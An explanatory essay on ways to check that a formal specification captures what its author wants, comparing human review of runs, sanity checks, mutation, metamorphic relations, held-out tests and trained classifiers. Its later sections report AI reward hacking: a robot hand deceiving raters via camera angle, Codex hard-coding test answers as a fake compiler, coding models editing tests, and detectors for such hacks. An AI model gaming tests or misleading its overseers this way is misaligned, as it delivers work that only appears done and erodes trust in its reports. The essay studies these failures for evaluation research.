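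The participants were also comparing traces with a sentence that somebody else had written, and the researchers knew the correct verdicts in advance. The study measures how reliably people apply a clear requirement to a concrete case. An author who watches a delivery has no written sentence to misread, but nobody else can check the author's verdict. It seems reasonable to expect more disagreement when the requirement is only in somebody's head.

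In the access-control study, participants who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the readers to end up with no policy at all. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so they didn't test whether the difference was significant. Ending up with no policy was an error, because a correct one was available, but the user could see that something had gone wrong and try again. A reader who chose a slightly too permissive policy got no such warning.

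### When a program stands in for the person

Roy and Huang's method uses the same kind of question as PICK but starts from far more formulas. Their learner considers every formula up to a certain size, as many as 5.1 million in their tests. It picks one as its current hypothesis, finds another that also agrees with all the verdicts so far, and generates a trace on which the two disagree. The verdict on this trace rules out one of the two, along with every other formula that conflicts with the verdict. In its exhaustive version, the learner stops only when no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis.

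If the right formula is among those considered and every verdict is correct, the exhaustive version always finds it or an equivalent one. It did so for all 36 formulas in the tests. On average it needed 16.2 verdicts when a trace could be any sequence of events, and 12.5 when the trace had to be possible in a particular environment, such as a simulated taxi service. Both averages include the verdicts collected before the learner has a hypothesis.

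But these verdicts came from a program that evaluated the correct formula on each trace, so the averages measure how many questions the method asks, not how well people answer them. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong verdicts to future work. A single wrong verdict could do a lot of damage, because the learner permanently discards any formula that conflicts with it. A person who judges 95% of traces correctly has only a 44% chance of judging 16 in a row without a mistake, and any mistake would make the learner discard the right formula.

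The learner can also ask for a hint in words, such as whether a required event is missing. Roy and Huang did simulate errors in these hints. When the learner used incorrect hints to narrow its search, its success rate fell from 100% to between 54% and 74%. An author who gives the right verdict may therefore still do harm by explaining it incorrectly.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) also replaces the user with a program that has the correct answer. Its system, Monty, translates English statements about Java code into formal assertions. When two plausible translations remain, Monty generates a case on which they differ and asks which verdict the user intended. On the main set of 416 statements, this happened only 9 times with each of the two language models tested. Even with perfect answers, one of the models ended with the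 correct translation in only 7 of its 9 cases, perhaps because neither remaining translation was right in the other two.

The results with simulated users still indicate that a well-chosen series of questions can be short, which matters if a person's time is the main constraint. But evidence about how well people judge behaviors has to come from studies with people, such as PICK's and the small TiCoder study with 15 developers described earlier.

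### The hours it takes

A person who spends two minutes on each of 1,000 satisfying behaviors needs 33 hours. In the earlier batch, where 20 of the 1,000 are unwanted, they would see one unwanted behavior every 100 minutes on average, and their attention would very likely suffer. Prasad and colleagues warn that a long series of questions, however simple, exhausts people and leads to errors.

One remedy is to watch a random sample of 100 behaviors, which takes a little over three hours. On average the sample contains two of the 20 unwanted behaviors, and it has a 12% chance of containing none. If it contains a throw, the author learns that throwing is possible, which may be enough to fix the specification. But the other unwanted behaviors may be of a different kind, and the sample will probably miss a kind that occurs only once or twice in the batch.

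Roy and Huang found that random runs can miss most wrong formulas. They also tried a faster version of their learner, which sometimes stopped at a wrong formula. When they tested its answers in the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21. So a reviewer with perfect judgment could have watched 300 runs for each formula and still approved 114 wrong ones. The missed errors affected at most 0.2% of random runs. That might be tolerable if the robot acted at random, but a planner that minimizes time will pick a rare behavior whenever it is the fastest.

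This is why the choice of which behaviors to show matters. PICK and the learner by Roy and Huang both reduce the number of verdicts needed by looking for traces on which their candidate formulas disagree. Nobody has a list of candidate formulas for the thrown parcel, the trolley and the blocked exit. A solver could instead look for satisfying behaviors that differ as much as possible from those the author has already seen, but somebody would have to define "differ". If the definition covers only the robot's route, a change in how the parcel reaches the desk won't count as a difference.

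A verdict on one behavior also doesn't automatically apply to the next. After the author rejects one throw, the solver may offer another from a slightly different spot. To stop this, the author needs a new proposition, "thrown", and a clause that forbids it. That means writing a formula, the task the defenders wanted to spare the author. Having an example to work from makes this easier than before, but Greenman and colleagues' results suggest that the author will still get it wrong fairly often. Without such a formula, somebody has to keep rejecting throws or train a classifier to do it.

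Siu and colleagues raise a related practical objection. They expect operators to be more likely to check the rules a robot follows than to work through many individual runs. Rules cover every run at once, but people in their experiment judged such rules correctly less than half the time, so the wider coverage is of little use unless people get much better at reading them.

### What the recording shows

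A person can only judge what is in the recording. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's judgments of short video clips. One task was to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. They knew what grasping was, but the camera angle kept them from seeing that the hand wasn't doing it.

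The blocked emergency exit is a less dramatic case, and a camera pointed at the desk would miss it. A reviewer who can see the corridor still has to know where the exit is and keep watching after the parcel arrives. With several cameras and a floor plan, the reviewer can catch the problem, but each review then takes longer than the two minutes assumed in the 33-hour estimate.

PICK avoids this problem by keeping its examples very small. According to Prasad and colleagues, traces of two or three states are enough to tell even large LTL candidates apart, and people can judge these quickly. They left out database queries because a user has to compare a query's output with the underlying tables to judge it, and participants in an earlier study by other researchers had trouble with this even when the databases were small. Judging a full recording of a robot in an office is probably more like judging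 a query's output than judging the row of colored lights. A short trace leaves out the details that make a recording slow to judge, such as how the parcel landed and where the trolley went.

An organizer with 1,000 recordings and one reviewer must therefore choose which recordings the reviewer sees. If another judge selects them, the reviewer can correct that judge's false alarms but never sees the unwanted behaviors it missed.

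## The case for a second specification

A second formula can check all 1,000 recordings in less time than a reviewer needs for a few of them. It always gives the same result for the same run, and anyone who doubts a result can read the formula. Defenders of this approach argue that the formula doesn't have to capture the author's whole intent to be useful, since one that catches only throws is enough to remove them.

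A second formula also gives the author something to compare with the first, which is how the audit of CLEVER exposed its faulty references. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, note that engineers who verify a system built by hand can check the system and its specification against each other. They can't do this with a solver's plan, because it always satisfies the formula.

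There are four main kinds of second check. These are invented versions for the delivery robot:

| Kind of check | Version for the delivery robot | Catches among B to D |
|---|---|---|
| Further property | The parcel must not land faster than 0.5 meters per second | B |
| Generic sanity check | List everything in the log that the formula never mentions | None by itself |
| Metamorphic relation | Run the same morning with and without the order; apart from the parcel, the office should end up the same | C and D |
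| Held-out test | After the delivery, order something that is on the trolley | C |

### A property from another author

Suppose a colleague who has shipped glassware adds a rule in signal temporal logic, which can refer to measured quantities:

G(landing → impact ≤ 0.5)

The arrow means "if ... then". "Landing" is true at the moment the parcel touches a surface, and "impact" is its speed at that moment in meters per second. Setting the parcel down gently satisfies the rule, and throwing it does not. The trolley and the blocked exit also satisfy the rule, because neither affects how the parcel lands.

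If 8 of the 20 unwanted behaviors in the earlier batch are throws, the rule has a recall of only 40%. But if it raises no false alarms, the share of passing behaviors that are unwanted falls from 2% to about 1.2%.

The relocation claim is partly right about this rule, because the rule's author had to choose a speed limit. A falling object reaches 0.5 meters per second after about 1.3 centimeters, so the rule also flags a robot that drops a parcel from two centimeters above the desk, which is a false alarm if the parcel is a box of cushions. A limit of 2 meters per second would pass a drop from 20 centimeters, which could break a glass. The limit is easy to find and change, though, and its error is smaller than that of the first formula, which allowed any speed.

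The best evidence that properties written by outsiders find real errors comes from *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which tested the specifications of six real systems that other teams had formally verified. One of its methods was to write small proofs about particular cases, for example that the specification rejects a certain output for a certain input. Such a proof works much like a software test, but for the specification instead of the program.

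One of the systems was QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the contents of a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest. Its specification includes a model of what a dishonest computer can do. Goldweber and colleagues weren't experts in the system, but they wrote down cases that they expected the model to allow or forbid, and found three errors:

- The model stopped a dishonest computer from forwarding some signatures it had received, so it was too weak an opponent.
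- It let a dishonest computer send honest computers' signatures that it had never received.
- A loosely specified function let any computer, even an honest one, immediately send a message with a full set of approving signatures.

The errors largely cancelled each other out, so the proof of the whole system still passed. When the researchers corrected the first error, the proof failed, and they constructed a case in which the system violated its safety property. QBFT's authors confirmed all three errors.

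Goldweber and colleagues also planted errors in five simple specifications and caught all of them with 70 of these small proofs. That result is weaker evidence, because the same team planted the errors and wrote the proofs. A thorough set of proofs took a few hours of work for some systems and several days for the largest.

### Checks that need no knowledge of the task

Other checks look for formulas that hardly anyone would write on purpose. Consider this one:

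G(request → F grant)

A formula might require a grant at some point after every request. A system can satisfy it by granting every request or by never receiving one. If no request ever comes, the formula holds vacuously, which means that part of it has no effect on the verdict. One could replace "grant" with anything and the run would still satisfy the formula. A program can detect this without any information about what requests and grants are.

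*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) applied three generic checks to formulas from a user study. Thirty people had used a graphical tool to turn English requirements for a car into formulas. Twenty came from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and ten came from industry and had some experience. Each formula had to pass one check before it went on to the next.

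| Check | Question | Formulas checked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Can some runs satisfy the formula and others violate it? | 87 | 5 |
| Redundancy | Does every clause affect which runs satisfy it? | 82 | 9 |
| Vacuity | Does every proposition affect which runs satisfy it? | 73 | 5 |

Of the 87 formulas, 19 failed. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the car's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One participant instead wrote that at some moment in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every possible run satisfies this formula, including one where the car stays parked. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in that period, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the condition holds. If the speed is over 100 for the whole period, the condition holds at the start.

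The tool reports each problem to the person who wrote the formula, who then decides what to change. Another formula from the study shows why a program shouldn't make that decision. The requirement was that at every moment in the first 40 seconds, the speed will go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. A participant wrote this correctly but added a clause that kept the speed over 100 for the whole 40 seconds. The wrong clause implies the correct one, so the tool reported the correct one as redundant. Deleting the reported clause would have left the mistake in the formula.

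The 68 formulas that passed weren't necessarily right. A formula with a speed limit mistyped as 120 instead of 160 would pass all three checks. F delivered ∧ G ¬red passes them too, so the checks give no warning about B, C or D. Ehlers and Raman built a tool that produces similar reports for specifications of automatically constructed controllers. They state that it can't detect when an engineer misunderstands what the system is for, and that people should usually make the corrections because the corrections have to capture the designer's intent.

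A single run can also satisfy a requirement vacuously. Dokhanchi and colleagues simulated a car with an automatic gearbox and tested it against four requirements from an earlier benchmark. One requirement limited how soon the car could return to second gear after shifting down to first. In 1,989 of 2,000 runs the car never made that downshift, so those runs were no evidence that the gearbox met the requirement. Checking a run for vacuity is quick, since the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the formula and the length of the recording. Checking a formula without any runs can be slow, and one formula from the user study took 11 hours.

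For another requirement, the check seems to have exposed an error that Dokhanchi and colleagues don't mention. The English version requires the speed to exceed 80 within ten seconds and the engine speed to stay below 4,500 from then on. The formula has "if" where the English has "and", the same mistake as in the formula that a parked car would pass. In 1,996 of 2,000 runs the car never reached 80 in time, so those runs violate the English requirement but satisfy the formula. Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest looking for better test cases, which would help with the gear requirement but wouldn't correct this formula. The check flagged something odd without using any knowledge of cars, but a person still had to work out what was wrong.

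IronSpec's even simpler sanity check warns if a specification's guarantees about a piece of code don't mention some of the inputs or outputs. Newcomers often specify a sorting program by requiring only that the result be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this. The check gives its most serious warning here because the guarantee never refers to the input.

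This check is only about 300 lines of code, but it helped Goldweber and colleagues find five specification errors in three of the six real systems. The specification for an Amazon Web Services encryption library would have accepted a program that encrypts every message as a single zero byte. The actual programs appeared to be correct in all five cases, so the danger was that a later, faulty version would also pass.

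A check like this would list the parcel's speed, the trolley's position and the robot's parking place as things the delivery formula leaves open, provided the log records them. These are roughly what goes wrong in B, C and D. But the list would also include the battery's temperature and the angle of each wheel, so the author would have to pick out the entries that matter.

IronSpec also uses mutation, which means making small changes to a specification to see whether anything notices them. It needs a program with a proof that it meets the specification, and works like this:

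1. Make one small change to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <.
2. Discard the new version if it is equivalent to the original or weaker, since the proof would then pass anyway.
3. Discard it if it has become vacuous.
4. Run the whole proof again with the new version.
5. If the proof passes, ask a person whether the original was meant to allow the behaviors that the new version forbids.

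For the delivery robot, a program might change F delivered to F G delivered, so that the parcel must eventually reach the desk and stay there. All five behaviors satisfy the new version. The author would learn that the original also allows a robot to deliver the parcel and then take it away, which is a real gap in the formula but different from the ones that B, C and D show. Like PICK, mutation can't add a missing proposition.

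Mutation led Goldweber and colleagues to errors in two more systems, although the developers of one already knew about theirs. In all, 61 changed specifications survived every step, and the researchers classed 13 of them as false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 that came from real systems, so more than half of the warnings about real systems were false. The other 36 came from small practice specifications with known errors, which raised the overall precision. Some of the false alarms were still useful because they made the researchers suspicious of QBFT's model of dishonest computers, where they then found the three errors through handwritten proofs.

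*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) changes the program and leaves the specification alone. If a changed program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak. Goldweber and colleagues had decided against changing programs because they expected more false alarms.

The IronSpec study found ten errors, and the developers of the systems confirmed all of them. No tool decided that a specification was wrong. Goldweber and colleagues write that "human intuition is always the final oracle".

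The relocation claim only weakly applies to the generic checks, because they contain very little that anyone could get wrong. The rule that a specification should mention its inputs is the same for sorting, encryption and deliveries, so a misunderstanding about deliveries can't make it wrong. But for the same reason, the rule contains no information about what someone specifying a delivery wants. The limit on impact speed does contain such information, so it catches the throw but can also be wrong.

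### Comparing runs with each other

A tester who doesn't know the right result may still know how two results should be related. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. The tester may not know how many lesions there are, but could require the program to find the same number in an upside-down copy of the image. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation.

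In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) used metamorphic relations to test policies, which are programs that choose an action in each situation. When a policy crashes a simulated car, the policy may be at fault, or the crash may have been unavoidable. Finding out directly would require knowing how well the best possible policy could do, which is usually too hard to compute. Eniser and colleagues instead compared the policy's performance in that situation with its performance in an easier or harder version.

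One test case is a two-lane highway. Removing a car from a traffic situation s gives an easier situation t. Anyone who can get through s can get through t with the same moves. So if the policy gets through s but crashes in t, the crash was avoidable.

The argument also works when the traffic is partly random. Let p(s) be the probability that the policy fails from s, and p\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. Since t is easier, p\*(t) ≤ p\*(s). If the policy does worse on t than on s, then

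p(t) > p(s) ≥ p\*(s) ≥ p\*(t).

So some other policy would fail less often from t, which means the tested policy has a bug there. The tester doesn't need to know the value of p\*.

Eniser and colleagues tested neural-network policies in three games with obstacles. They designed the easier and harder versions by hand, mostly by removing, adding or moving obstacles, which took hardly any knowledge of the games. For each situation, their program tried up to 500 variations. It found thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained policies. Nobody knows how many bugs the policies had, so the fraction it found is unknown.

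A faster version of the test compares single runs that share the same random events. This can raise false alarms, because a decision that leads to a crash under one set of events may be the best decision on average. Eniser and colleagues report that most of the situations it flagged contained real bugs. The variations must also be small, since even a poor policy will succeed if the new situation is much easier. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues later derived suitable relations automatically for a class of planning problems and found bugs much faster than existing search-based methods.

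However, these tests are meant to find avoidable failures, so somebody has to define failure first. If failure means violating F delivered ∧ G ¬red, then B, C and D are successes. A robot that throws its parcel in both a cluttered office and an empty one passes the test. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

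A different relation would work better for the delivery robot. One could simulate the same morning twice, once with the delivery order and once without it, and require the office to end up the same apart from the parcel. In C, the trolley ends up in the red zone only if there was an order. In D, the robot ends up at the exit, but without an order it would have stayed at its dock. Both behaviors violate the relation, and whoever wrote it didn't have to think of trolleys or exits. The main advantage of comparing runs is that a specification can rule out other changes without listing them.

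The relation still misses the throw, because it makes an exception for the parcel. It also raises a false alarm whenever the robot leaves a door open or nudges a chair. To reduce these false alarms, the author has to add exceptions, and each can be a mistake. For example, the relation no longer catches D if it ignores where the robot parks, an exception that might seem reasonable because the robot has to park somewhere.

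Relations can also depend on unstated conditions. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) warns that a plausible relation may be invalid for inputs that violate such a condition. For example, removing a trolley from the corridor makes a delivery easier, unless the parcel is on the trolley.

### Tests that the search never sees

The author can also withhold some tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured what such tests catch. They gave 30 programming tasks to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and revise programs on their own. The tasks ranged in size from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000 lines.

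Each agent received a task description and visible tests, which check features one at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. In the database task, visible tests separately check whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The description requires these combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

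The visible tests act as the first specification here, and the agents nearly always satisfied almost all of it. The held-out results varied far more, as these programs show:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with features that didn't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler that looked up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
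| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| C compiler built by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

To make the compiler with stored answers, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up the right entry. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler. The search strategy, AIDE, chose the lookup table because it passed more visible tests. Three of the four people behind SpecBench also helped develop AIDE, so they were reporting a failure of their own tool.

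Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together, or from unusual cases the program handled badly. Someone who needs a working database would not want the program in either case.

Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The relationship was loose (R² = 0.21), but the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps, though none eliminated them.

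In an earlier study, the same team asked AI models to speed up routines that run on graphics processors. The aim was to train complete models faster, but in 73.8% of cases the routine ran faster in isolation without speeding up training.

Showing the agents more tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points. On the C compiler task, it rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code.

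SpecBench's 2,783 held-out tests all had to be written, and any of them could be wrong. Each task comes with a reference program that passes every test, so no test is impossible, but a test could still reject another program that satisfies the description. That would widen the gap just as a faulty program does. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests are finite, so a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct. A later section compares these tests with other judges of the same programs.

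The compiler built under human supervision shows that a second set of tests can expose faults the first missed, but only if it covers behavior the first left out. Its developers had worked against an established suite of over 900 C programs, and it passed them all. But that suite checks whether correct programs run correctly, not whether the compiler rejects incorrect ones. The compiler accepted, for example, a function call with too many arguments and a variable defined twice. SpecBench includes 61 tests with invalid programs, and these account for almost all of the 14.5-point gap. If Zhao and colleagues had also left out invalid programs, the gap would have been close to zero and the fault would have stayed hidden.

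A combined test for the delivery robot could follow the first order with a second one, for something on the trolley. After behavior C, the trolley is in the red zone and the robot can't get to it without breaking the original rule, so the test catches C without any new requirement. It passes B, because a thrown parcel is already on the desk when the second order arrives. To catch D, somebody would have to think of the emergency exit first and then write an order that takes the robot through it.

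## The case for a classifier trained on labelled behaviors

People can write a rule about impact speed only if they realize that impact speed matters. But someone who dislikes a delivery and can't say why can still label the recording as unwanted. Defenders of learned classifiers argue that enough of these labels can replace a rule. A model trained on a few thousand labelled recordings can classify millions that nobody has time to watch.

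*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about language model outputs. People who look for harmful outputs often start with an existing classifier, which assumes that somebody has already defined what is harmful. Casper and colleagues think the real task is more like finding "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles".

Researchers who wanted to find false statements by a version of GPT-3 collected 20,000 of its statements and had two people label each one. At first the labels were "true" and "false" by common knowledge. After reading through the statements, the researchers found that many were opinions or too vague or obscure to classify, so they added the label "neither", which was applied to 18% of the statements.

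For comparison, they trained a second classifier on CREAK, an existing set of claims labelled true or false. For each classifier, they then trained a program to write prompts whose answers would be classified as false. The answers found using the CREAK classifier tended to be toxic or violent text that made no true or false claim, while those found using the classifier trained on the new labels touched on political misinformation. The two classifiers had learned from different statements as well as different labels, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which mattered. But when ChatGPT relabelled the 20,000 statements using the same three categories, the resulting classifiers failed in much the same way as CREAK's, so the human labels seem to have been important.

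This is good evidence that people can develop a definition by looking at examples, but weaker evidence that a model can apply it. The classifiers trained on the human labels recognized 90% of true statements in a validation set but only 44% of false ones and 19% of the "neither" ones. Casper and colleagues say that accuracy wasn't important for their purpose, guiding a search, but a recall of 44% would be poor for a judge.

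### Five steps from recordings to verdicts

| Step | For the delivery robot | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sample behaviors | Record 1,000 runs that satisfy the formula | None of the runs ends in front of an exit |
| Label them | People mark each run as wanted or unwanted | The instructions ask only about the parcel |
| Choose features | Turn each run into numbers, such as landing speed | The numbers leave out where the robot parks |
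| Train a model | Fit the model to the labels | All the throws happened to take place in the morning, so the model flags mornings |
| Set a threshold | Flag every run that scores above 0.5 | The threshold was right for a test set with many more unwanted runs |

### How little a clean sample rules out

A classifier needs examples of unwanted behaviors, which are rare in many settings. Labelling the earlier batch of 1,000 runs takes 33 hours and yields 20 unwanted ones. If only one of these blocks an exit, the classifier has one example of that behavior to learn from.

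Research on software testing ran into this problem long ago. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (Fontes and Gay, 2021) reviewed 22 studies, only four of which trained a model to give pass or fail verdicts directly. Such a model needs many failed tests to learn from, which means somebody has already found those faults and presumably fixed them. The labels have to come from people or from an existing oracle, which reduces the need for a new one. Fontes and Gay also point out that a trained model repeats its mistakes until somebody retrains it. Many of the studies used very simple programs, such as one that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. Models have improved greatly since then, but training one to give verdicts this way still requires labelled failures.

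*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) shows that examples of unwanted behavior are still scarce. The researchers wanted recordings of AI research agents cheating, but agents told not to cheat rarely did, and those that did cheated in only a few ways, such as making up results. So the researchers listed types of cheating and inserted artificial examples into the recordings. Their benchmark has 41 natural cases and 128 artificial ones. This solves the shortage, but the artificial cases can only cover types of cheating that the researchers had thought of.

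Suppose someone labels n randomly sampled runs and finds nothing unwanted. If a share p of all runs is unwanted, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%, or 10 unwanted behaviors in a batch of 1,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require 3,000 clean runs, which take 100 hours to watch. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never misses an unwanted run. If the reviewer overlooks a quarter of them at random, the bound rises to about 4/n. If the reviewer never notices blocked exits, the review gives no bound on how common they are.

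The bound applies only to runs drawn at random in the same way as the sample. Suppose 1% of satisfying plans include a throw, and a plan with a throw is always faster than one without. A solver generates 300 random plans and keeps the fastest. It will choose a throw if there is at least one among the 300, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

So a rate of throwing that 300 clean samples can't rule out is enough to make this robot throw almost every parcel.

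The author could sample the plans that the solver actually chooses. The bound then holds for that solver, but a change to the solver requires a new sample. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, show that behavior can change abruptly. In one simulation, a neural network controls a car joining a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the reward measures average speed. Smaller networks learn to merge, while larger ones learn to stop the car on the ramp, which keeps the highway traffic fast and leaves the passenger stuck. Someone who had labelled only the smaller networks' runs would have had no example of a car stopped on the ramp. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards, and with four of them the true objective dropped suddenly as the networks grew.

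### Learning from acceptable behavior alone

One response to the shortage is to collect only acceptable behavior and flag whatever differs from it. Pan and colleagues tried this on 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. Each detector compared the actions of the policy under test with those that a single trusted policy would have taken.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Two of their detectors used the same measure of difference between actions, but one took its average over a run and the other took its range, the largest value minus the smallest.

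| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies | Problematic | AUC, average | AUC, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Highway merge, speed instead of commute time | 23 | 7 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic response, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

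Neither detector was reliable, since each fell below 0.6 on at least one task, as did a third that used another measure of difference. The average did better on three tasks and the range on two, and someone without labels wouldn't know which to use. The groups are also so small that one or two policies could change a result noticeably. One of the researchers did all the labelling and left out ambiguous policies, so the detectors were never tested on anything like behavior E, the late delivery.

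These detectors were only baselines and were not trained on examples of bad behavior. More recent work on AI agents mostly trains detectors on labelled examples of both good and bad behavior, and these detectors score much higher.

### A small difference in the labels

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 173,561 attempts by a small coding model to solve programming problems. Some attempts used shortcuts, such as storing the expected answers or, where the model was allowed to edit the tests, changing them. A larger language model labelled most of the recordings, and a simple rule labelled the rest.

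Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of labelling runs. The first marks every run that contains a shortcut as positive. The second marks a run as positive only if the shortcut worked, meaning the program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. If the model deletes one failing test but another test still fails, the run is positive under the first scheme and negative under the second.

On problems where the model could edit the tests, classifiers trained only on successful shortcuts recognized successful shortcuts well, with AUCs from 0.88 to 0.99. Their AUCs fell to between 0.13 and 0.65 when they had to recognize any attempted shortcut. An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier tended to score honest work as more suspicious than attempted shortcuts. Training on all attempts raised these AUCs to between 0.96 and 1.00.

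Both labels are reasonable to ask for, and an organizer could easily choose the wrong one. If the organizer asks reviewers of the delivery robot whether anything broke, they will label every throw that lands safely as "wanted". The classifier would then learn that throwing a parcel is fine as long as nothing breaks.

Labels can also be incomplete. The final version of the data has 34,273 runs with shortcuts, and 8,413 of them were found only after Jiang and colleagues extended the labelling beyond an initial screening. A second language model agreed with the labels on 95.9% of an earlier set of 107,035 runs, and people assisted by a language model agreed on 97.0% of a sample of 305. This suggests the labels follow their definition well, but high agreement can't show that the definition is right.

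The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on new programming problems. It also used the coding model's internal states, a method covered in a later section. But in the setting where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved editing them, so a high score there may mostly reflect how well a classifier recognizes one kind of cheating.

In robotics, the usual label is whether the robot succeeded. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on robot runs labelled as successes or failures and tests it on tasks it hasn't seen. Such labels are useful for catching failures like dropped objects, but a detector trained on them would learn to pass B, C and D.

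### A classifier that can't reject D

Suppose the engineers record three numbers about each delivery. The last column shows a fourth fact, which they leave out.

| Behavior | Minutes to deliver | Landing speed (m/s) | Trolley moved (m) | Left out: final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | Dock |
| B (throw) | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | Dock |
| C (trolley) | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | Dock |
| D (blocked exit) | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | Emergency exit |
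| E (late) | 122 | 0.2 | 0 | Dock |

A classifier computes its score from the recorded numbers, which are the same for A and D, so it must give both behaviors the same score and either pass both or flag both. More labels don't help. If 100 runs share these numbers and 4 of them end at the exit, the most accurate score the model can learn is 4% for all 100. A threshold below 4% flags 96 good deliveries along with the 4 bad ones, and any higher threshold misses all 4.

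In practice, something else in the recording may distinguish D. If the exit is farther from the desk than the dock is, the robot uses more battery power to get there, and a model given the battery level could learn to flag D by its higher battery use. It would then pass a robot that blocks a nearer exit.

If the engineers add the robot's final coordinates, the model can learn to reject D, provided the sample contains such runs and the labellers object to them. But if every example involves the north exit, the model may learn only that one spot in the building is bad. Recording the distance to the nearest emergency exit would fix this, but somebody has to think of exits to choose that feature, and they could then write a rule instead.

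*VLA-FAIL* (2026) gives evidence of how much the choice of signal matters for real robots. It combines two failure signals, one that did well when the robot made fast, jerky movements and another that tended to detect more failures when the robot repeated the same action endlessly. Each did well on some tasks, but only the combination was reliable across tasks.

A recording of an agent's run may not contain the evidence needed to judge it. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model an agent's task, recorded run and result, and asked whether the agent had exploited the evaluation. The model missed 65% of the exploits and falsely flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The correct labels were based partly on other sources, such as the grading program's code. The model had no special training for the task, but training couldn't have supplied facts missing from its input.

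### What the model picks up

A model can also learn something its makers didn't intend. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small classifier on Terminal-Wrench, a public collection of recordings of AI agents working on computer tasks. All the hacks in it came from agents that had been told to hack, and this instruction was still visible in the original recordings. On those recordings, a model that only counted the words in an agent's first two actions reached an AUC of about 0.97, because it had learned to recognize the instruction.

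Belenky and colleagues therefore used versions in which a language model had rewritten the agents' messages to remove such references. They then discarded 1,246 of these 3,632 recordings because they still appeared to mention the assignment. However, only the hacks had been rewritten, so the classifier could have learned to recognize rewritten text.

The finished classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and caught 83% of the hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers roughly estimate that it costs about a ten-thousandth as much per recording as a large language model. If it did equally well on the delivery batch, its precision would be only about 25%, because hacks are much rarer there than in the researchers' own data, where they made up about a third of the recordings.

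They then removed the agents' written reasoning from the classifier's input and left the commands and their output:

| Classifier | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the reasoning | 0.947 | 83% |
| Trained with the reasoning, tested without it | 0.621 | 9% |
| Trained and tested without it | 0.763 | 23% |

So the classifier relied mainly on what the agents wrote and much less on what they did. The hacks the last version missed consisted mostly of ordinary commands for listing and reading files, which looked just like legitimate work.

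Some evidence suggests that training helps with recordings from sources not used in training. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined data on reward hacking from different research groups, each with its own way of labelling. They trained detectors on all but one source and tested them on the one left out. Training raised the average AUC on five of the six sources they tried.

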